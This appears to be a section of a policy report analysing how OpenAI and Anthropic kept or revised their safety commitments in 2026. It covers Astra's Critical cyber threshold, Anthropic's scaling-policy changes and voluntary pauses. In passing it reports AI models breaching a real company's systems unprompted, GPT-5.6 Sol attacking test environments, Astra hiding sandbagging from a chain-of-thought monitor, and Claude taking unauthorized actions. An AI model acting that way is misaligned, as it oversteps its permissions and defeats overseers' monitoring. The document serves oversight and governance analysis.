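| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports that its largest training run and many smaller jobs are still on hold |
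| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra and publishes its system card |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including Astra. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it gets. OpenAI gave no exact dates for the pause, but it seems to have ended by 18 August.

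OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It announced stricter controls and paused "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" them, while work that met the controls could continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios wrote that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability.

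By 18 August, some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a "significant number of workloads" remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It was holding its largest planned run until smaller experiments showed how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

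The large run, which was for future versions of Astra, restarted 21 days after the 7 August announcement. Astra itself went on sale 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

### The July dispute

On 25 July, Fortune reported that outside AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have a Critical model, because its models had broken into a real company's systems. If the experts were right, the halt clause applied about two weeks before OpenAI mentioned Astra.

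Their best evidence was that the models had chosen a real target that nobody had told them to attack. This resembles the second way of reaching Critical, in which a model is given a general goal and plans an attack to achieve it. But the definition also requires "novel" strategies and "hardened" targets, and the framework doesn't define either word. One breach is also far from enough to reach Critical the first way, which requires exploits in many critical systems.

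OpenAI replied on 7 August that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest then on sale, as High. It later added that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. That is reassuring about those products, but it doesn't show whether a model reached the threshold, because the framework measures what a model can do without such safeguards.

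The public evidence is not enough to determine whether a model had reached the Critical threshold in July. Under OpenAI's framework, only the company could order deeper tests, so the critics could not force an assessment.

### Whether Astra met the definition

OpenAI had better evidence for Astra. Its experts gave the model a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and 12 more to break out of the official release. It also found a way to take control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It used previously unknown flaws in each case.

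The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used serious zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

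OpenAI declared that the model had reached the threshold, although it could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems and cited Irregular's results in support. Avoiding that declaration would have been easier under the 2023 wording, because no test could show that a model can break into all software. However, the 2023 condition about new kinds of attack might still have applied.

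OpenAI's declaration on 7 August is better evidence that it was willing to accept a delay than the final declaration is, because much of the protection was still missing on 7 August. By 1 September the safeguards were ready, the large run had restarted and the release was two days away, so calling Astra Critical had few further consequences for OpenAI.

### The framework compared with what OpenAI did

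| Passage in the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Strengthened its research systems after the July breach and added controls for Astra on 7 August | Yes, though the breach prompted much of the work |
| Halt further development until Critical standards are specified | Paused only the Astra work that fell short of new controls | Disputed |
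| Have safeguards during development | Isolated and encrypted the model, monitored its use of tools and tested its alignment before staff could use it | Largely, by OpenAI's account |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August but still applied the 2025 version on 1 September | No |
| Confirm before release that the safeguards are sufficient | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership approved the release | Yes |
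| Publish test results and information about safeguards | Published a system card, including a summary of its internal safeguards report | Yes, in summary |

OpenAI did most of what the framework required, and some of it was expensive. The exception is the halt clause. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe pauses and stronger safeguards, but none of them mentions the clause or explains how these measures relate to it.

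### What "specified" requires

On one reading, the clause let OpenAI continue as soon as it had written down a suitable standard. This is the ordinary meaning of "specified", and OpenAI had dropped the 2023 requirement for safeguards to be in place. The matching clauses for biology and AI self-improvement require OpenAI to specify the "safeguards and security controls" themselves, but the cybersecurity clause adds the word "standards" after that phrase. The difference may be careless drafting, but it favours the lenient reading.

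A complete halt could also be counterproductive. The 2025 clause has no exemption for safety work, so if "development" covered everything, OpenAI would have to stop the training and tests that make a dangerous model safer. A sensible reader would probably interpret the clause as allowing such work, which the 2023 version allowed.

On the stricter reading, OpenAI had to stop all development of Astra before deciding which work could resume. The clause has no exception for work that meets interim controls. The framework describes Critical models as presenting "severe dangers" and calls for "extreme caution", which would be odd if the company could avoid a halt by writing a memo the same day. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so readers could reasonably assume that the update would include the missing standard.

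The two readings are closer than they seem. If no standard exists when the condition is met, OpenAI must halt until it specifies one. Once a standard exists, OpenAI may continue any work that has adequate safeguards, which is roughly what it did. The verdict therefore depends mostly on when the standard was specified.

| When the Critical standard existed | What the clause required | Whether OpenAI complied |
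|---|---|---|
| By 7 August | No general halt | Yes |
| Between 7 and 28 August | A halt to Astra's development until that date | Only in part, if capability training continued before then |
| After 28 August | A halt that included the large run | No |

This table uses 7 August as the date the condition was met, because OpenAI described Astra that day in almost the same words as in its earlier precautionary declarations, which it had made without waiting for proof. OpenAI could argue for 1 September, when it formally reached its conclusion. By then it had new requirements in place.

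### When the standard existed

OpenAI had published no Critical standard before August. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards appendix gives examples for High models only, and its required security practices are also for High models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, repeats the Critical definition as "Tier 3" of its cybersecurity risks, but its section on safety mitigations sets no separate requirements for that tier.

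OpenAI could have had an unpublished Critical standard. On 7 August it already had "strengthened security control requirements" that it could use to decide which work to pause. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, the halt could have lasted less than a day.

Later statements suggest that the standard was unfinished. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks since the breach, and that other work was still under way. On 1 September, it said that it had held back the larger runs "while we established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment, and that it had meanwhile continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

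OpenAI delayed the largest run and restarted it only after setting the requirements for a Critical model, which fits the halt clause well. The smaller Astra work fits less well, because some of it apparently continued before OpenAI had settled those requirements. An internal document dated before 7 August could change this assessment, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

The nearest thing to a public Critical standard came on 1 September, four days after the large run restarted. It requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks and to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions the model takes by itself. Neither requirement includes a number for judging whether a safeguard is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made the same complaint about the High standard in April 2025, calling it "super vague".

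On the available evidence, the commitment took effect in part. OpenAI acknowledged that the condition was met while its safeguards were incomplete, accepted weeks of delay, and strengthened its protections before the release. It probably did not halt Astra's development as its published wording required. The July claim belongs under "condition disputed".

### How much the rule contributed

Both the breach and the threshold slowed OpenAI down, but only the slowdown caused by the threshold is evidence that its commitment worked. OpenAI's own accounts make it possible to roughly separate the two effects.

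| Measure | Main cause OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The breach |
| Stronger isolation of research systems | The breach, then extended for Astra |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the 7 August controls | The threshold |
| Monitoring Astra whenever it uses tools, not only in training and tests | The threshold |
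| Holding back the largest run | Both |

The two-week pause, the most visible part of the slowdown, is weak evidence that the framework took effect, because OpenAI would probably have paused after such a breach even without a published threshold.

It is harder to tell how much the threshold delayed the largest run. At most 21 days of that delay came after the announcement about Astra, so the threshold can't have added more than that. It may have added much less, since OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems because of the breach. The threshold is also part of the reason Astra was released later, but OpenAI hasn't published the release date it had originally planned.

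The breach also made the commitment easier to keep. Journalists, officials and OpenAI's own staff were already watching, so the penalty for going ahead was higher. The breach may also have made the company's leaders take the expected harm more seriously. A model that crossed the same threshold when fewer people were watching would have been a harder test of the commitment.

OpenAI accepted a delay while at least one close competitor, Anthropic, carried on. In August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios. OpenAI's delay is the best evidence in this case that competition doesn't rule out a response that puts a developer at a disadvantage, although it lasted only weeks.

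### What the response cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, but did not say how much money they cost. Automated detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work.

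OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run those models), though the figure varies a lot between jobs. If the company monitored half of its inference, for example, the overhead would be about 10 percent of its total inference compute. Unlike a pause, this overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does.

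Testing the safeguards also took computing time. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, or about 1,200 chips running for a week. OpenAI describes this as a partial count.

OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). To decide what to fix first, defenders demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks involving this work with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI opened the programme to a limited group first, so other defenders had to wait.

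### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI made the decision to release Astra internally, as it had with earlier models. It published a summary of the internal report behind the decision and withheld details that could help attackers. Withholding those details is reasonable, but it means outsiders can check the decision only through the test results OpenAI chose to release and the work of the testers it invited.

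Some of those results were encouraging. OpenAI used the July breach as the basis for tests that gave a model a very hard problem and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks, and they found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

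Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that saw only its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

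These were mostly tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had too little time to test whether the model could do so while carrying out tasks. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

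OpenAI's framework allows release once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people who applied that test to Astra worked for the company that wanted to sell it. Astra may well have been safe enough to release, but an outside audit, as in the 2023 example, would have helped.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment, and intended to involve outside organisations. Abdullahi thought the bigger test would be whether the next version turned the emergency safeguards into permanent requirements (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

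No new version of the framework had appeared by mid-November. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its approach by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This approach follows the pattern of the Astra safeguards. But the document describes current practice, so it is easier to change than a commitment, and it doesn't replace the halt clause. OpenAI has not announced what the rewritten framework will require of Critical models.

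The gap matters because the 2025 framework has no level above Critical, so a future model could be far better at hacking than Astra without crossing another cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI would still have to assess whether its safeguards were sufficient for that model, but if the Critical standard now counts as specified, nothing can trigger the promise to halt anymore.

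## Changing the commitment before it binds

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under a rule that it had loosened but kept. Anthropic went further and, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause that had been the centre of its framework. Nine months later, it announced pauses that no written condition required.

### The pledge from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, and that commitment stayed in its policy through three revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But Anthropic kept changing which conditions would trigger the commitment and what the company would then have to do.

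Some of these changes loosened the policy. Originally, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered the ASL-3 protections. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this condition into a checkpoint that led only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had chosen the condition as a stopgap and now thought such a model wouldn't need those protections. It also dropped its fixed sixfold safety margin, because nobody could yet estimate a margin that precisely.

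The same revision tightened the policy in one important way by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. This requirement led to the precautionary declaration for Claude Opus 4, so at least one revision made a response more likely.

Anthropic made two smaller edits shortly before ASL-3 took effect. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't develop in neat levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

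On 14 May, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records the edit. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control, from the threats it covered. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

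Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that a biological attack was more likely to come from the many people who might jailbreak the model. It may be right about the number of employees, but a single thief could publish the weights, and then anyone could use the model without its safeguards.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the steps it thinks every developer should take.

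| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new kinds of weapon | Apply the same protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against state-level thieves |
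| Sabotaging important work | Describe the risk and the monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that leads to catastrophe |
| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and test alignment and safeguards | Make a strong argument that covers theft by leading states, misuse by insiders up to the chief executive, and dangerous goals in the model |

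Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously presented some of the right-hand column as its own commitments. The most demanding of these was security against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

The new policy relies heavily on publication. In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to more than 60 pages and includes a review of the analysis by Claude.

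These reports are long, but Anthropic decides what goes in them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the chief executive's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge the risk. The reviewers see an almost complete version, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their criticisms, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop if they disagree with it.

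The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The company promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. It keeps former goals on a public page, so they are less likely to disappear unnoticed the way many corporate climate targets did.

Anthropic set a public target of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It had only moderate confidence of meeting that date, but according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* it finished on 6 October 2026. Public targets can apparently still drive preparation. But this target did not require Anthropic to hold back a model, so meeting it is weak evidence of what the company would do if one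 did.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December. The May 2026 revision changed the threshold for new kinds of weapon. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of Covid-19. The threshold now requires more ability but less damage, so it isn't clear whether a model would meet it sooner or later than before.

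### Anthropic's case for removing it

Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level. Its main argument for changing this commitment is that the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If Anthropic stopped and less careful developers didn't, it argues, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems.

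When Anthropic wrote the policy in 2023, it hoped that governments would have acted by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, so that it would never have to meet the hardest requirements alone. It got part of what it wanted when OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union began to require them. But in February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the US federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that serious discussion of safety had made little progress there.

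Anthropic's ambiguous test results, described earlier, were too weak as proof of danger to prompt legislation. The company therefore faced requirements that it might be unable to meet alone and that no law imposed on its rivals.

Anthropic had never fully defined its highest safety levels, so it could instead have kept the pledge and defined them in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, because few outsiders would have noticed that the pledge no longer required much.

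Williams and Freund compare three options the company had. It could have kept the pledge, paused when necessary and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for reckless rivals, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the third, although their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative".

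### The case against

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that "from this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He accepts that Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, and thinks ending the experiment openly is better than pretending it works. But he regrets that Anthropic gave up its record of not breaking promises lightly.

His description goes slightly too far. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish its reports, and pay for a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its procedures. But none of these promises requires it to stop because a model is too dangerous, except in the narrow situations described in its competitor clauses.

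The old pledge had effects that a report can't easily reproduce. Williams and Freund argue that, because of the pledge, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They are unlikely to react the same way if the company reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. Other developers, many of which copied Anthropic's framework, may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

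They add that if the real obstacle is the lack of collective action, Anthropic should have pressed harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying the most capable models.

A harsher criticism is that a promise was never binding if the developer withdraws it as its condition approaches. Williams and Freund partly agree, since they had already thought a pause unlikely and the policy had always contained some exception for rivals. But many readers took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. For more than two years, Anthropic could benefit from their trust while keeping the right to withdraw the pledge.

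The keep-or-break test described earlier shows why the right to revise matters so much. Let $R$ be what a developer loses, in trust and resignations, by openly revising its promise. A developer that wants to go ahead will choose whichever is cheaper, breaking the promise or revising it, so it keeps the promise only if

$$rT < \min(P, R) + aH$$

In the earlier example where rivals carry on, a penalty of 4 for breaking the promise was enough to make the developer keep it. But if the penalty for revising it is only 1, the developer loses 4.2 by revising and going ahead, compared with 6 by delaying, so it revises. Raising the penalty for a breach makes no difference as long as the penalty for revising stays low.

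Openly revising a commitment is still better for everyone else than quietly breaching it, because customers, employees and governments know that the commitment has changed and can object or legislate. But openness doesn't restore the response that people were relying on. Congress likewise changed its deficit limits in public, which was honest but did not reduce the deficit.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic need not publish a change until the day it takes effect. A notice period would help. If a weaker rule applied only to models that Anthropic started training several months after publishing the rule, the company could still correct its mistakes but could not use a revision to release a model it had already built.

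### How near the condition was

Anthropic acknowledged in February that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. How long before depends on the threshold.

| What Anthropic removed or narrowed | Date of the change | When it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | 31 March 2025 | Around the launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 |
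| Protection of weights against more kinds of insider | 14 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Special safety case for models that can automate entry-level AI research | 24 February 2026 | Possibly at once |
| Promise to pause without security against state-level thieves | 24 February 2026 | By 10 November 2026, if the old and new thresholds are equivalent |

The threshold for entry-level research was the closest to being crossed. Anthropic judged, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it, and two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold. But Anthropic was already publishing much of the analysis that crossing it would have required, so the change spared the company little work.

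The next threshold mattered more, because it concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI research and called for much stronger security. Version 3.0 kept a threshold of this kind and also used it to define the "highly capable" models in the competitor clauses. Anthropic later clarified that the doubling in the threshold's definition refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, at double the pace it would grow $9 \times 9$, or 81-fold.

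*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic first told investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" that condition, the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, 259 days after removing the pledge, Anthropic filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published a system card concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card's finding concerns a single model, while the later conclusion is about the direction of the company's research.

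The comparison with the old policy is imperfect. The current definition counts acceleration that Anthropic merely expects, so the company may have met it earlier than it would have met the old one. But if the old pledge had still applied, Anthropic would have had to show that it could protect its weights from state-level thieves, pause, or openly invoke its exception for rivals. Under Version 3.4, it has to continue with its own plan and keep reporting. The case belongs under "rule rewritten" because Anthropic removed the promised response before declaring the condition met.

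A company learns most about a rule's faults as it gets close to applying it, so timing alone doesn't establish bad faith. The November declaration gives some support to Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring thresholds, because the company declared this one based on a forecast once less was at stake. Its duty to tell investors about important risks may also have contributed to the declaration.

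### Slowing down by choice

Anthropic and its rivals held back several times in 2026 when no written condition required them to. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. It set no date for a general release of models this capable, and made wider access depend on better safeguards. Its policy had no threshold for this danger. According to Williams and Freund, Version 3.0 of the policy had removed the references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously listed as an ability under assessment.

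Anthropic had seen no need for a pause like OpenAI's in August, but by 1 September it had disclosed one of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

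On 12 September, the four largest developers made statements in favour of a slower pace. Amodei's was an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ball reports that two things had changed his mind since 2023, when he thought calls for a pause premature: AI systems were now helping to build their successors across the industry, and OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face.

He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which adds scrutiny but doesn't by itself slow AI development. Later in September, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-6.1 release. By late November, Anthropic had brought in evaluators from organisations including METR and SecureBio.

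Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the most specific measures on 30 November. They include a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the next model, and a pause in releases that has no fixed length. News reports partly merged these two measures. Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to a model's release, but Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, makes clear that they apply to pretraining.

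| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Classifiers against misuse reach the standard Anthropic thinks more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No date given | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security in January |
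| Use of a new frontier model for research into more capable ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | The 14 days run out |

Three of these measures end when Anthropic judges its own work good enough. The 14-day wait, by contrast, has a clear condition, a small response and an automatic end, so it is effectively a new if-then commitment, although Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

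Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in his forecasting group's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He estimates that if the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

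Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks is a long time to give a rival, so the delay can be a large commercial sacrifice even if it does little to slow dangerous abilities. It also gives Anthropic time to protect its weights, which Lifland's estimate doesn't count.

Investors may not have seen the pause as a large sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours about a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend, so the rise may have had another cause. Anthropic did give up some research capacity, because it was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

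### Whether the old rule shaped these choices

The pause in releases looks much like what the old policy would have produced. Anthropic held models back because its classifiers weren't good enough, and it had originally developed those classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. The company had spent more than two years treating safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and that habit may have outlasted the rule that created it.

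The pretraining delay also resembles the response Anthropic had abandoned. The old policy called for a pause if the company couldn't protect the weights of a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Twenty days after declaring that it had met a similar threshold, Anthropic announced a short delay, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. The threshold may have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

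The company also faced other strong pressures. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition had declared it unsafe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the general point that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite the disadvantages to itself and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see.

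Anthropic had no threshold for hacking when it imposed limits on Mythos Preview, which is the best evidence that developers don't always need a rule to restrain themselves. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach probably didn't depend on a rule either. Rules seem to have helped most by getting companies to put safeguards, staff and routines in place beforehand. A company that never made those preparations might find it harder to slow down by choice.

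### Discretion under greater pressure

Discretion has advantages. Leaders can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, and they don't have to settle an argument about wording first. They can also stop only the dangerous work and let safety research continue, which OpenAI's halt clause did not clearly allow.

The weakness is that leaders decide both whether to slow down and when they have done enough, at a time when they can see exactly what they would lose by slowing down. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is an if-then commitment in form, but its condition is a belief of the company's own leaders, which no test result would oblige them to hold. In the same passage he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

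The restraint of 2026 also took place under fairly favourable conditions. OpenAI had slowed down too, employees across the industry had asked for a slower pace, and the summer's incidents were fresh in people's minds. Each of these made it easier to delay or harder to go ahead. None of the delays with a stated length required a company to wait many months while a rival took its customers. Johnson interprets the November essay to mean that Anthropic doesn't intend to stand by while competitors pass it, and that it hopes its own pause will encourage others to call for a larger one.

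The use of discretion is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer will accept a delay of weeks when attention is high and its rivals are also being cautious. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long delay in a close race, the case for which Anthropic withdrew its promise.

A developer could make such choices easier to rely on by publishing the conditions for resuming work on the day it pauses. These conditions would describe a model and a problem the company already understands, unlike a threshold written years ahead. Anthropic did something similar internally when it set criteria for its reassigned teams. If it also published what it needs to see in January before pretraining begins, outsiders could tell whether the work was finished or the company had decided to stop waiting.

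## Who besides the developer can make a commitment take effect

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to slow down and when they had done enough, but others can influence those decisions. Campaigners can publicise a broken promise, employees can report one, evaluators working inside a company can dispute its test results, and governments can fine the company, sue it or keep its models off the market.

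### Public scorecards

Publicity is the weakest of these checks. Outsiders can compare a developer's promises with its public record, which can make it more embarrassing for the developer to skip a promised response or quietly rewrite the rule. But the only penalty is lost trust, and outsiders can't judge what the developer doesn't disclose.

Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including on testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the promises into a scoring rubric and graded each company on public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each scored at least 60 percent.

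A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Many of the promises were vague, and the White House had set up no way to monitor them or tell the public what companies had done. A company that kept a promise without publishing the evidence could therefore score badly.

The Seoul pledge of 2024 was easier to check because it had a deadline. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Ten months after the deadline, METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That leaves twelve of the twenty signatories with a framework for severe risks.

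Some companies also published their safety results late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks afterward. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises.

A few signs suggest that public exposure changes what companies do. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework. The Midas Project drew attention to this, and xAI published the framework in August, though it might have done so anyway. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after widespread criticism of agreements that barred former staff from disparaging the company.

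Amodei describes a less visible pressure that comes from job candidates. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures. Even if he is right, candidates can reward only practices they can observe, and nobody can observe whether a company will halt until the condition is met.

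### Employees

Employees can see test results that outsiders can't, so they are well placed to notice that a model has reached a threshold or that managers have avoided saying so. They can also report that a promised safeguard is missing.

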